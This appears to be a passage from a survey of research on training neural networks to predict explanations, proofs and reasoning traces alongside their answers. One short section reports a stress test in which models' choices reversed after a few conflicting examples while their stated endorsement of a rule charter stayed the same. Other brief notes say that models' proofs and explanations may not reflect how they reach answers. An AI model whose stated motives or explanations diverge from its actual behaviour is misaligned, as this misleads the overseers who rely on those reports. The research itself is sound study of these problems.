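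A network with two flexible heads can generally compute such functions. Training may favor solutions that use the same features for both outputs, and WReN's gain on PGM's neutral split suggests that something like this happens. But the theorem covers a learner that picks any function consistent with the examples, so it doesn't account for gradient descent's bias toward some of those functions.

### When explanations cannot help or do harm

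I(ε) is never smaller than ε, so explanations never worsen this guarantee if some function in the family matches every answer and every explanation. Altabaa and colleagues also prove a lower bound. With fewer than log(1/δ)/I(ε) examples, there is a probability of at least δ that some function with an answer error of at least ε fits all of them. The dependence on I(ε) is therefore not just an artifact of the proof.

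For infinite families, d has to measure the complexity of explanations and answers together, which can differ from the complexity of the answers alone. The comparison between d/I and d/ε is therefore not guaranteed to hold.

Explanations can also hurt learning if no function in the family fits them. In an extreme example from the paper, one function gets every answer right, but no function gets any explanation right. A learner that counts an example as correct only if both the answer and the explanation are right can't tell the functions apart, whereas a learner that ignores the explanations can still find the right answers. Barrett and colleagues' network that saw only the candidates was close to this case, and it lost accuracy when it also had to predict the rules.

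Altabaa and colleagues checked their predictions in two small simulations. The first used finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move between a few states, and then accept or reject the string. The explanation for each answer was the machine's sequence of states. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that learning the answers without error would take about 600 times fewer examples with explanations, and the measured reduction was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. Revealing only the first few states gave much of the benefit.

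The second simulation used a rule that computes each new bit from a weighted sum of the previous eight bits. After 16 steps, the last bit is the answer. The number of examples needed was predicted to fall by a factor of 6, and it fell by a factor of about 5.

The agreement is good, but both simulations listed all the functions that fit the data and picked one at random, without using a neural network. Both families also have a built-in link between explanation and answer, since the final state or bit determines the answer.

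### Does a longer trace require more examples?

Other results concern traces that a model generates before its answer, a setting that *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced. A fixed rule reads the question and outputs one symbol. It then reads the question and the symbols produced so far, outputs the next symbol, and repeats this until it has taken T steps. The last symbol is the answer. A learner can train on the whole trace or on only the question and the final answer.

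With answers only, the required number of examples can grow in proportion to the number of steps, T. Hanneke and colleagues show this with a family of rules that each contain an infinite secret string of bits. If the text so far is the beginning of that string, the rule outputs the next bit, and otherwise it outputs 0. The VC dimension of a single step is 1. But after T steps, the family can give any combination of answers to the T inputs 0, 00, 000 and so on, so the VC dimension for the final answers is T. Hanneke and colleagues also prove that, for other families, this VC dimension can grow at essentially any rate between constant and linear.

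With full traces, Joshi and colleagues had shown that the requirement grows at most with the logarithm of T. Hanneke and colleagues removed the dependence on T altogether. Their theorem covers two symbols, and they note that it extends to any finite set of symbols. It has the following assumptions:

- The same deterministic rule produces every step.
- The family of rules has a finite VC dimension d.
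- Some rule in the family reproduces all the training traces exactly.
- New questions come from the same source as the training questions.

A trace with T steps effectively contains T examples of a single step, all from the same rule. This explains why the learner doesn't need more traces when the traces are longer, even though a longer trace has more places to make a mistake.

The 2026 bound by Hanneke and colleagues has an extra factor that can be exponentially larger than d. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives another bound without T for learners that receive examples one at a time, and converts it to the ordinary setting. This bound depends on the Littlestone dimension, which is infinite even for some very simple families, such as thresholds on a line.

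Zhiyuan Li (2026) then proved the best possible bound of this general form in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*. Learning to reproduce an entire trace exactly takes no more examples, up to a constant factor, than learning a single step does in the worst case. The theorem allows any set of symbols and traces of varying length, but it assumes that one shared deterministic rule fits the data perfectly and that every run eventually stops.

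The method behind that proof is far too slow to use. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) presents a practical alternative, which trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and chooses each symbol by majority vote. This reaches the optimal rate when there are two possible symbols, and for larger finite sets it comes within a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of symbols. The vote works because different predictors tend to make their mistakes at different steps. For traces of 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05, the formula for the number of predictors gives 16.

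A single predictor that fits all the training traces can still need a number of examples that grows with log T in the worst case. Ordinary training produces a single predictor, so the number of examples it needs may not be completely independent of trace length. The growth is slow, though, since log T only triples when traces go from 10 steps to 1,000.

### Random traces and computing time

Language models usually choose each symbol at random from a probability distribution, a case the theorems above don't cover. A trace then contains only one noisy sample of each step. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) shows that the earlier result doesn't hold in this case. For some families, learning the final answer's probability from traces takes arbitrarily more examples than learning a single step to the same accuracy.

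A weaker guarantee still holds for traces of M steps. The learner needs at most as many examples as it would need to learn one step with an error M times smaller, where the error measures the difference between predicted and true probabilities. Longer traces can therefore still require more data, because small errors in the probabilities add up.

Traces can nevertheless greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Doron-Arad and colleagues analyze a rule that computes the probability of the next bit from a weighted sum of the last d bits. For traces of d² steps, learning from full traces takes at most about d/ε examples, whereas learning from answers alone takes about d²/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 100, full traces reduce the number of examples by a factor of at least about 100.

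Enough data is also useless if no practical method can find the right function. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes the main benefit of traces as computational. If each step is a yes-or-no decision based on a weighted sum, every trace breaks down into single-step examples, and linear programming, a standard method, can find in a reasonable time weights that fit them all. For the random version of this rule, Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that no efficient method can learn from answers alone in general, assuming that a well-known problem about noisy data is as hard as researchers believe.

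This advantage depends on the traces following one consistent rule. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) shows that learning can be efficient when the traces come from a single reasoner, but gives hardness results for traces from a mix of reasoners. Two people can reach the same answer by different steps, so mixing their explanations can remove the regularity that made each step easy to learn.

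### Theorems that apply to a side output

The theorems on trace length don't cover a network like WReN. They assume that a single rule generates every symbol in a trace, ending with the answer, and that it uses the earlier symbols as input when it produces the answer. WReN has no such built-in link between explanation and answer.

Writing the answer before the explanation would not help much. Zhiyuan Li's theorem would still apply to the whole string, since it covers exact reproduction of every symbol. But the network would then produce the answer in a single step, and learning that step from answers alone already has the same worst-case bound. The theorem therefore would not guarantee that adding the explanation reduces the number of examples needed.

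Kervadec and colleagues' analysis covers a side output only if program prediction separates the reasoning modes as they assume. The theorem in *CoT Information* covers both designs without that assumption. For a side output, though, the theorem's usefulness depends on whether the network can output one rule while applying another. If it can, I(ε) may be no larger than it would be without explanations.

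To get the stronger guarantees, a designer would have to make the network generate its explanation first and use it to compute the answer.

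## Agents that learn to predict verbal explanations

Learning theory guarantees little for an explanation that is only a side output. But Lampinen, Roy and colleagues found in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2022) that such an output can determine whether a network learns a relational task at all. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent takes actions in an environment and occasionally receives a number called a reward. Training makes actions more likely if they tend to lead to more reward, but never gives the agent an example of the right action.

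Such an agent has much less to learn from than WReN, which received the correct panel for every puzzle. The agent gets one numerical reward after dozens of moves.

### Four objects in a room

The agent has to find the odd one out among four objects. One object differs from the other three in a single attribute, and the values of every other attribute come in pairs. For example:

| Object | Color | Shape | Texture |
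|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | purple | triangle | striped |
| 2 | green | square | striped |
| 3 | purple | square | checkered |
| 4 | purple | triangle | checkered |

Object 2 is the odd one out because nothing else is green. An agent that compared only the first three objects could not identify it, because among those three, object 1 is also the only triangle and object 3 the only checkered object. The agent therefore has to compare all four. It also can't learn to always choose green, because in the next room two objects may be green.

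Lampinen and colleagues built the task in two environments. In the 2D version, the agent sees the whole room from above and chooses an object by walking onto it. The objects vary in color, shape, texture and position (for example, in a corner or against a wall). In the 3D version, the objects vary in size instead of shape, and the agent has a first-person view, so it often has to compare an object with others it can no longer see. The agent gets a reward of 1 for choosing the odd one out and 0 for choosing any other object.

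### The language head

An image encoder turns each frame into a vector. A transformer serves as the agent's memory, combining this vector with the previous reward and with earlier steps. Its output goes to several heads. One gives a probability for each action, another estimates future reward, and a third, a small recurrent network, outputs a sentence word by word. All the heads share the encoder and transformer layers.

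Lampinen and colleagues chose the weight β on the explanation loss to make the two kinds of loss roughly equal in size early in training. In the main experiments β is 0.033, compared with the 10 that Barrett and colleagues used. The explanation loss is summed over the words, and the vocabulary has 1,000 words, so an untrained head that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of log 1,000, or about 6.9, per word. A seven-word sentence then contributes about 48 before weighting and 1.6 after it.

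The action head never receives the sentence, and the loss doesn't reward the agent for acting in line with it. Lampinen and colleagues preferred this side output to a bottleneck partly because earlier work on classifying images from a few examples had found that descriptions help more as a side output.

The environment automatically generates two kinds of explanation. Before the agent makes its choice, the environment generates a property explanation whenever the agent is next to an object. This has the form "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner." After the choice, it generates a reward explanation. If the choice was right, the explanation might be "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped." If the choice was wrong, the explanation lists all the attributes that the object shares with others.

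Only the reward explanation gives a reason. The property explanation describes the object and would be the same whether or not the object was the odd one out. Lampinen and colleagues count it as an explanation because it picks out the attributes that matter for the task.

### From chance to over 90%

The table shows how often the agents chose the right object, in percent, with the standard deviation across five training runs in 2D and three in 3D. Guessing would score 25%.

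| Environment | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 2D | 91.3 ± 0.7 | 61.9 ± 2.2 |
| 3D | 92.7 ± 1.4 | 29.5 ± 0.7 |

These tests measure whether the agent learns the task at all. They are not held-out tests, since the rooms come from the same generator as in training. Without explanations, the 3D agent barely learns the task. A plausible cause is that it gets no gradient toward recognizing textures, since doing so earns no extra reward until it can also compare them. Consistent with this, agents in the 2D environment learned to predict the explanations well before they mastered the task.

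The 61.9% in 2D combines very different results for different attributes. Agents without explanations learned to solve the task when position was the relevant attribute and partly learned it for color, but made little progress on shape or texture. When Lampinen and colleagues made an easier version in which only position or color could matter, these agents learned as fast as those with explanations. When only shape or texture could matter, they made some progress, unlike when all four attributes could matter. The easy attributes apparently interfered with learning the hard ones, and explanations prevented this.

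The researchers also trained agents on one kind of sentence at a time, with only two runs for each. In 2D, either kind was enough, although agents learned faster with both. In 3D, property explanations alone did about as well as both kinds together, while reward explanations alone helped less. Most of the gain in 3D therefore came from sentences that give no reasons. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that naming an object while passing it helps the agent's memory store the object's attributes in a usable form. If so, the sentences worked much like the labels that Gülçehre and Bengio gave to each block of an image.

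### One reward, three possible rules

The confounding experiment tested more directly whether the content of an explanation matters. In every training room, three objects had the same color, shape and texture, and the correct object differed from them in all three. An agent could earn every reward by attending to any one of these attributes. Some agents trained without explanations, and the others received explanations that mentioned only color, only shape or only texture.

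In the test rooms, one object had a unique color, another a unique shape and another a unique texture, while the fourth had no unique attribute. The table shows the percentage of the time agents chose each object, averaged over three training runs.

| Object chosen in the test | No explanations in training | Explanations of that attribute only |
|---|---|---|
| Unique color | 55.4 ± 2.6 | 95.5 ± 0.9 |
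| Unique shape | 24.2 ± 7.6 | 87.5 ± 2.9 |
| Unique texture | 15.4 ± 6.7 | 86.2 ± 0.9 |

Without explanations, the agents tended to choose by color, the easiest of the three attributes. Explanations about texture raised the share of texture choices by 71 percentage points, even though the training rewards did not favor texture.

This is strong evidence that the target shapes what the network learns. The three groups with explanations had the same kind of rooms, the same rewards and similar sentences. If the extra loss had only regularized the network or strengthened the gradient in general, there would be no reason for one group to follow shape and another texture. All the sentences were true, so correct explanations of the same success can lead to different behavior, depending on what they mention.

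Explanations probably have this effect because colors and shapes still combine freely across training rooms, even though the right object is always unique in both. To name shapes correctly, the agent needs its shared layers to detect a triangle whatever its color. Once those layers represent shape clearly, comparing shapes may be the easiest way for the agent to earn its reward.

The experiment provides less evidence about faithfulness. An agent that learned sentences about shape usually chose by shape, so its explanations broadly matched its behavior. But in one test in eight it didn't choose the object with the unique shape, and its language head couldn't have given an accurate reason for those choices because it had only learned to mention shape. The choices also don't show whether the two heads use the same internal features, because each could read shape from the shared layers in its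 own way.

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated the confounding experiment with agents that learned only by imitating an expert's recorded actions. The agents again followed whichever attribute the explanations had mentioned, so the effect doesn't depend on learning from rewards or on the agent's own exploration. This is not an independent replication, because the two papers share several authors and a lab.

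### A few conflicting examples

Training sets are rarely perfectly ambiguous, and a newer experiment with language models suggests that the effect may be fragile when they aren't. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose a ship for a trading route. They first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit, and others on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. The 8,192 ship-choice examples that followed fit both motives equally well.

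The researchers then tested the models on cases where the motives conflict. The models chose according to the documents they had read 90% of the time for the charter and 92% of the time for profit. This closely resembles the result with color, shape and texture. But when the researchers replaced just 164 of the examples with ones that favored the opposite motive, those figures fell to 13% and 46%.

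In conversation, the models that had read about the charter still endorsed it about as often as before. A model's choices can therefore reverse without a change in what it writes about its motives.

The comparison is loose because these documents came before the main training, while the explanations in the 2022 experiment continued throughout it, which may make their effect harder to override. Still, none of the confounded training rooms contained a counterexample, so the figures above 85% might drop sharply if even a few rewards contradicted the explained attribute.

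### Experiments with a magic wand

Lampinen and colleagues also made a version in which the agent has to find out for itself which attribute matters. Each episode has four rooms, and the same attribute (color, shape or texture) determines the reward in all of them. In each of the first three rooms, the agent can use a magic wand to change one attribute of one object. In the last room, the wand doesn't work. One object there has a unique color, another a unique shape and another a unique texture, and the right choice earns 10 points instead of 1.

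No object is unique at the start of the first three rooms, so the agent has to make one unique. In the easy rooms, all the objects are identical. The agent can change the color of one and pick it up, and if it gets a reward, color is the relevant attribute. In the hard rooms, the values come in pairs. If two objects are red and two are blue, turning one red object blue leaves only one red object, which the agent has to pick up. Testing two attributes is enough, because if neither earns a reward, the third must be the relevant one.

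The reward explanations in this version also named the relevant attribute, as in "incorrect, the dimension is shape, and other objects are squares." Agents trained with explanations scored 96.9% on easy episodes and 90.5% on hard ones. Agents trained without them scored 24.0% and 24.6%, no better than guessing. Agents trained with only property explanations learned nothing on the hard levels, so reward explanations were essential here.

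The sentences reveal a hidden fact, but they serve only as training targets, much like the laboratory results in Caruana's pneumonia study. To predict "the dimension is shape," the network has to remember which attribute it changed and whether a reward followed. The agent needs the same information to choose correctly in the last room, where it has no explanation. It could in principle learn this from reward alone, but it would have to discover both how to experiment and how to use the result before either skill reliably led to reward.

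The imitation agents also learned to experiment. In 2023, Lampinen and colleagues tested them on held-out cases where all three attributes had the hard, paired arrangement, and they succeeded even though at most two attributes had it in training. Imitation agents that weren't trained to predict explanations learned and generalized less readily, even though they had an expert to copy.

### Scrambled sentences and other controls

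Lampinen and colleagues also tested scrambled explanations, which the 2018 study of matrices did not. These sentences contained randomly chosen attributes unrelated to the room, and they brought no benefit in any experiment that included them. However, a random sentence is impossible to predict, so this control doesn't test whether the network would benefit from a target that it can learn but that has little to do with the task.

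In the 2D experiments, all the agents also had to reconstruct the pixels of each frame, which requires far more information than a sentence does. The agents without explanations still reached only 61.9%. When the researchers removed reconstruction, the gap between agents with and without explanations remained. Reconstruction was therefore neither sufficient for good performance nor necessary for explanations to help.

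In another control, on about 10% of steps, the agent had to predict a randomly chosen sentence that could have occurred in that room, regardless of what the agent had done. Agents learned the basic 2D task much more slowly, though they eventually did about as well as with normal explanations. In the wand experiments they learned nothing. The researchers conclude that explanations should depend on what the agent does. Part of the reason may simply be that the target is noisy, because the agent can't predict which of four objects a random sentence will describe.

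Giving the sentences to the agent as input did not help, even though a property explanation states exactly the attributes that the agent needs to compare. Supplying them as both input and target was worse than using them only as a target, presumably because the network could just copy the sentence. Agents that start with no knowledge of language may also learn to ignore such an input more easily than they learn what it means. Lampinen and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations in the prompt did help a large language model, which had already been trained on language.

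The last control used rewards instead of sentences to teach the attributes. In half of the episodes, the agent received a word such as "red" and earned a reward for choosing the matching object. This did not noticeably speed up learning of the odd-one-out task, even when each task had its own action head. Explanations may work better because they give more frequent feedback. A property explanation trains every attribute each time the agent stands next to an object, whereas the matching task gives one reward per episode.

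### Template sentences and few runs

Lampinen and colleagues trained each kind of agent only two to five times. The small number of runs makes the finer comparisons, such as those between the two kinds of explanation, less certain, but it hardly matters for a difference of 63 points with standard deviations below 2.

A more serious limit is that the explanations are generated automatically. They are always correct, appear at the right moment and follow a fixed template with a few slots. Human annotators would be less consistent, and these experiments don't show how much inconsistency the method can tolerate.

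The agents also had no prior knowledge of English, so to them "triangle" was an arbitrary symbol, much like a position in a meta-target. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that targets without language would probably work too. The results are therefore evidence that the content of the explanations helps, not that it has to be expressed in words.

All the tasks are variations on finding the odd one out. The researchers expect that agents could learn most of them without explanations, given enough data or more elaborate training methods. They did tune the learning rate separately for agents with and without explanations, so a badly trained baseline is less likely to explain the gap between them than it was for the Pentominoes.

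In *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on 60 tasks in a grid world. In many of them, the agent has to create an object by bringing others together, under rules it isn't told, and the only reward comes at the end. The agent's extra head predicts a five-line text containing its position, the goal, the current subgoal, whether its last action brought it closer, and what it is carrying.

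Over ten runs per task, the text made no difference on the easy tasks, which agents could solve without it. It improved results on all 15 medium tasks and on 40% of the hard ones, but no agent solved the hardest. As in the odd-one-out experiments, the second target helped most where reward alone gave too little guidance, but it did not help when agents never reached the reward.

Nasir and colleagues also tested parts of the text on two medium tasks. The goal and subgoal alone helped little or not at all, while the lines about position and the last action were enough for good results. The goal comes closest to a reason for acting, so here again describing the situation helped more than explaining the action. The target also contained facts the agent could not observe directly, such as its exact position. The study had no control with scrambled text.

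### Explaining to oneself

People show a similar benefit, which psychologists call the self-explanation effect. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) asked 14 eighth-graders to explain each sentence of a text about blood circulation as they read it. Ten others just read the text twice. Test scores rose by 32 percentage points in the first group and by 22 in the second. On the harder questions, which required inferences beyond the text, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. But the students who explained spent an average of 2 hours and 5 minutes on the text, compared with 1 hour and 6 minutes for the others, so extra study time could account for part of the difference.

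Researchers still disagree about how much the explanations contribute. Bichler, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism*, studied 115 university students who solved statistics problems with or without worked examples. Better self-explanations accounted for part of the examples' benefit, but only for some students, mainly those with less prior knowledge or a smaller working memory. An earlier study with the same design found no such effect.

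The parallel between the students and the odd-one-out agents is limited. The students came up with their own explanations, using language they already knew, and nobody told them whether the explanations were right, whereas the agents learned to reproduce correct sentences that the environment supplied.

A language model that trains on its own explanations is a closer match. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a small model attempt programming tasks and then explain how each attempt went. They trained the model only on the explanations, not on its actions. The share of tasks it solved on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task benchmark, rose from 44.2% to 49.2%. The same model trained with a standard reinforcement learning method reached 48.0%, a difference of only six tasks.

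The content of these explanations also affected the model's later behavior. When the researchers asked it to explain how it could have solved a task more directly, it then took 13.1% fewer turns per task, although no loss penalized long attempts. But the researchers had no correct explanations to compare with the model's own. Light and colleagues warn that this kind of training can reinforce mistaken explanations, and that the explanations do not faithfully describe the model's internal reasoning.

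## Algorithm traces, proofs and written rationales as targets

The odd-one-out agents learned one short sentence at a time. A trace or proof can run to thousands of symbols, with each step building on earlier ones, so a network can use the steps it has already produced to work out the next step and eventually the answer. A network that works this way still needs the explanation after training, unlike one that learns to explain only as an auxiliary task. Researchers have tried both designs, and evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

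### Imitating a textbook algorithm

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) covers 30 classical algorithms for tasks such as sorting, searching and finding shortest paths. For each input, it includes the correct output and a trace of the algorithm's intermediate states, called hints.

Insertion sort is an easy example. It takes the items of a list one at a time and slots each into place among those it has already sorted:

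5 2 4 3 1 → 2 5 4 3 1 → 2 4 5 3 1 → 2 3 4 5 1 → 1 2 3 4 5

The benchmark treats every item as a node in a graph and encodes the order as pointers. Each item points to the one before it, and the first item points to itself. In the second state, 5 points to 2 and 2 points to itself. The trace contains the pointers after each insertion, plus one marker for the current item and another for the place where it goes. The answer is the last set of pointers in the trace.

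Different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list through different intermediate states, so answers alone don't determine which algorithm a network should learn. The argument for training on traces of these states is that an algorithm works on inputs of any size, so a network that imitates it step by step should too.

A typical network for this benchmark works in cycles. An encoder turns the input and the current state into one vector per node. A graph neural network then updates these vectors by passing messages between the nodes, and decoders, which serve as the heads, predict the next state of the trace. The network feeds that prediction back into the encoder to start the next cycle. To keep training stable, Veličković and colleagues fed back the true state instead of the prediction half the time, but after training the network has only its own predictions.

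Such a network can compute with the steps it predicts, but it doesn't have to, because the vectors also carry over from one cycle to the next. The answer decoder takes these vectors as input, not the predicted trace.

Training inputs have at most 16 nodes and test inputs have 64, so the test measures generalization to larger inputs. A standard message-passing network scored above 90% on nearly all the algorithms at the training size, but at 64 nodes it averaged 45.0% across the types of algorithm and only 11.8% on sorting. Training on every intermediate state, or "hint", had not taught it procedures that work at any size. Veličković and colleagues nevertheless described hints as fundamental to progress in the field.

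### Training without the trace

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, question the use of hints, the intermediate steps of an algorithm, as training targets. They point out that somebody has to design the hints for each algorithm, and that a textbook algorithm proceeds one step at a time while a graph network can process all nodes at once.

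Rodionov and Prokhorenkova noticed that the usual comparison between networks trained with and without traces was unfair, because those without traces normally lose the whole feedback loop, and with it some computation in every cycle. They kept the loop but removed the loss on what passes through it, so the network could use it to carry any useful information. They also removed the items' position numbers where the answer doesn't depend on them, and set the number of cycles based on the size of the input.

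The table gives micro-F1 scores at 64 nodes for selected tasks, averaged over five runs. For pointers, micro-F1 is the percentage predicted correctly. Hint-ReLIC is a stronger way to train on traces, with an added loss that teaches the network to ignore parts of the input that don't affect the current step.

| Task | Answers only, standard | Traces, standard | Traces, Hint-ReLIC | Answers only, improved |
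|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation points | 82.0 | 88.9 | 98.5 | 94.6 |
| Strongly connected components | 57.6 | 38.5 | 76.8 | 66.4 |
| Topological sort | 84.3 | 87.3 | 96.6 | 94.6 |
| Shortest paths (Bellman-Ford) | 93.3 | 96.7 | 95.5 | 95.3 |
| Shortest paths (Dijkstra) | 95.0 | 93.4 | 97.7 | 97.0 |
| Shortest paths between all pairs | 40.8 | 46.5 | 72.2 | 42.2 |
| Minimum spanning tree (Kruskal) | 92.3 | 91.2 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
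| Binary search | 93.2 | 74.6 | 89.7 | 85.3 |
| Insertion sort | 77.3 | 75.3 | 92.7 | 90.7 |
| Heapsort | 68.5 | 32.1 | 95.2 | 90.7 |

Standard training on traces did surprisingly badly. In the full comparison of 18 tasks, even the unimproved network trained without traces beat it on 12, and the improved one beat it on 14. The second count slightly overstates the improved network's advantage, because the four sorting tasks are identical without traces. If sorting counts once, the improved network won on 11 of 15 tasks.

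The best result on sorting was 98.7%, from a network that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained on answers plus an added loss. The previous best was 95.2%, from Hint-ReLIC trained on heapsort traces. Any method that sorts by comparing items goes through the same steps for 3, 9, 5 as for 10, 40, 20, because the relative order is the same, so the added loss pushes the network's vectors for two such lists to match at every cycle. This loss gives the network information about the algorithm in the form of an invariance, the kind of hint that Abu-Mostafa started with in 1990. Without the added loss, the score was 90.7% with a standard error of 8.2 points, so at least some runs must have gone badly.

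Traces look more useful on graph tasks. Hint-ReLIC beat the best version without traces on 9 of the 11 graph tasks where both have scores, with a 30-point lead on shortest paths between all pairs. A network can therefore do without traces on some tasks, but the results don't justify dropping them in general. Traces seem to need an extra loss like Hint-ReLIC's to help reliably.

The insertion-sort experiment suggests why plain trace training is weak. On lists of 64 items, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova recorded the pointers after every cycle and checked how many already agreed with the network's final answer. In the trace-trained network, the pointers from the trace decoder bore little relation to the answer, although in insertion sort the last state is the answer. The researchers suggest that the network may treat the trace as a separate task. If so, it made little use of the trace in computing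 its answer, even though it fed the trace back into every cycle. The network trained without traces found almost all of its final pointers in the first few cycles, so it sorted mostly in parallel.

The theorems on learning from traces don't settle whether CLRS networks should be trained on traces. They don't cover test inputs four times as large as the training inputs, or networks whose answers don't come from the steps they produce, as seems to be the case for the insertion-sort network. A stricter design makes the answer depend on the steps by forcing the network's state to be the trace.

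### Proofs of family relations

Unlike an algorithm's trace, a proof contains only the steps that justify the answer, without the search that found them. *CLUTRR* (2019) is a benchmark of short stories about families, with questions whose answers are implied but not stated. In one example, Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, Florence is Gregorio's sister and Gregorio is Natasha's brother, and the question is how Florence is related to Betty. The proof has two steps. Gregorio is the brother of Betty's granddaughter, so he is Betty's grandson. Florence is his sister, so she is Betty's granddaughter.

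A story with k facts needs k − 1 derivation steps, so researchers can easily test networks on longer derivations than those in training. In the original experiments, networks trained on chains of up to three or four facts got steadily worse as the chains grew to ten.

Gontier, Reddy and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, tested whether writing a proof helps a model answer correctly. They trained small transformers on text that gave the story, then the question, the proof and the answer, so the model writes its proof first and can use it to produce the answer. A control model wrote "none" in place of the proof. Training stories had two, four or six facts, and test stories had two to ten. The models had seen every individual fact in training, but more than 40% of the proof steps in test stories with three or more facts were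 new.

When the stories were written in simple template sentences, the model that answered without a proof tended to outperform every model that had to write one, and it generalized better to longer derivations. None of the models did well with more than six facts. A proof-writing model with 145 million parameters did no better than a model with 2.5 million that gave only the answer.

The models' proofs were often wrong, and were rarely valid at lengths the models had not been trained on. To test whether this was the problem, Gontier and colleagues gave the models the true proof and asked only for the answer. All the proof-trained models then beat the control on stories with up to six facts, so their main difficulty was evidently in writing correct steps, not in using them. On longer stories, accuracy fell even with the true proof supplied. The text contained the answer, but at a position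 the models had never had to copy from.

The order of the steps also mattered. Models that learned proofs starting from the conclusion and then justifying it generally gave better answers but fewer valid proofs than models that learned proofs starting from the given facts. A model that starts from the conclusion states its answer in the first sentence, so the remaining steps can't change it. Reasoning in steps therefore seems to have helped little here, since models did best when the answer depended least on steps they had written themselves.

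Gontier and colleagues also warn that a model may compute its answer separately from its proof, which could give users "a false sense of explainability." The experiment with supplied proofs shows that the models can use a correct proof, but not how far they rely on the proofs they generate.

The study doesn't include a model that learns proofs as a separate output and can answer without writing one first. *PRover* (2020) is closer to that design. Its input is a set of facts and rules in ordinary English and a statement that may or may not follow from them. One module predicts whether the statement is true or false, a second selects the facts and rules that belong in the proof, and a third predicts how they connect. Training minimizes a joint loss over all three. After training, an optimization program assembles the predicted connections into a proof that meets constraints, such as having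 all its parts connected. The true-or-false module doesn't take the finished proof as input, so the proof is a separate output. The paper reports significantly better generalization.

Models in this family still quite often give a correct answer with an incorrect proof. *multiPRover* (2021), an extension that generates several proofs per question, reports a setting with 99.4% correct answers but a proof score of 87.9%. Each proof is a graph whose nodes are facts and rules, so a program can compare it exactly with the true one, and the lower score reflects errors in the proofs rather than differences in wording.

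### Rationales for language models

Written rationales are harder to check than algorithm traces or proofs, and for a while training models to produce them did not seem to improve their answers. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) reviewed four studies in which language models learned to generate human-written explanations alongside their answers, and none had found any improvement on the task itself. Hase and Bansal call it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model can learn to write coherent explanations without any effect on its answers.

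They suggest this is because a large pretrained model may already have the information in the explanation, or be able to infer it from the input. WReN and the odd-one-out agents were trained from scratch, so this reason doesn't apply to them.

Hase and Bansal's own experiments used explanations as inputs instead. For each new question, their system looked up explanations of similar training examples and added them to the text. On an artificial counting task, where the explanation names the numbers to count, this raised accuracy from below 65% to about 98% with 5,000 training examples. Without explanations, accuracy reached only 87% even with ten times as many examples. But on three real datasets, the same method brought no significant gain at any training size.

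One of Hase and Bansal's results is the opposite of what Lampinen and colleagues found with color, shape and texture. Hase and Bansal built training sets in which two features always gave the same answer, and supplied explanations that named the right feature. The model still scored only about 75% on test examples where the features could disagree, roughly what it would score by relying on both. But Lampinen and colleagues used their explanations as targets, and the tasks are too different for a firm conclusion.

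Two years later, *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) succeeded in using rationales as targets. It used PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, to answer questions and explain its answers, then trained T5, a much smaller model, on two tasks. A prefix on the input determines whether T5 outputs the answer or the rationale, and the loss is again the answer loss plus a weighted explanation loss. The two tasks share the entire network, with no separate heads. In use, T5 gets only the answer prefix and never writes a rationale, so the rationale is purely a side output.

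Hsieh and colleagues compared this with the more obvious method of having the model write the rationale and then the answer in one sequence. The table gives accuracy in percent for a T5 model with 220 million parameters. In the first two datasets, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. The third tests common sense, and the fourth consists of arithmetic word problems.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CQA | SVAMP |
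|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Rationale, then answer | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Rationale as a separate task | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

The side output gave the highest accuracy on all four datasets, but only the gain on ANLI is large, and the comparison doesn't include the variation across runs. Writing the rationale first made almost no difference and slightly lowered accuracy on two datasets. On the family stories, models also did worse when they had to write out their reasons first. A small model writes poor rationales, and when it writes the rationale and answer in a single sequence, its answer is conditioned on those rationales.

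Hsieh and colleagues also varied the number of training examples, a test that was missing for program prediction on photographs. With rationales, T5 needed only 12.5% of e-SNLI, about 69,000 examples instead of 549,000, to beat ordinary training on the whole dataset. It needed 25% of ANLI, 75% of CQA and 80% of SVAMP. This helps to reconcile the result with the earlier failures, because rationales help mainly when examples are scarce. On all of e-SNLI, they added just 1.1 points, which is easy to miss. Some of the earlier studies had also put the rationale and the answer into one sequence, which Hsieh and colleagues found to work less well.

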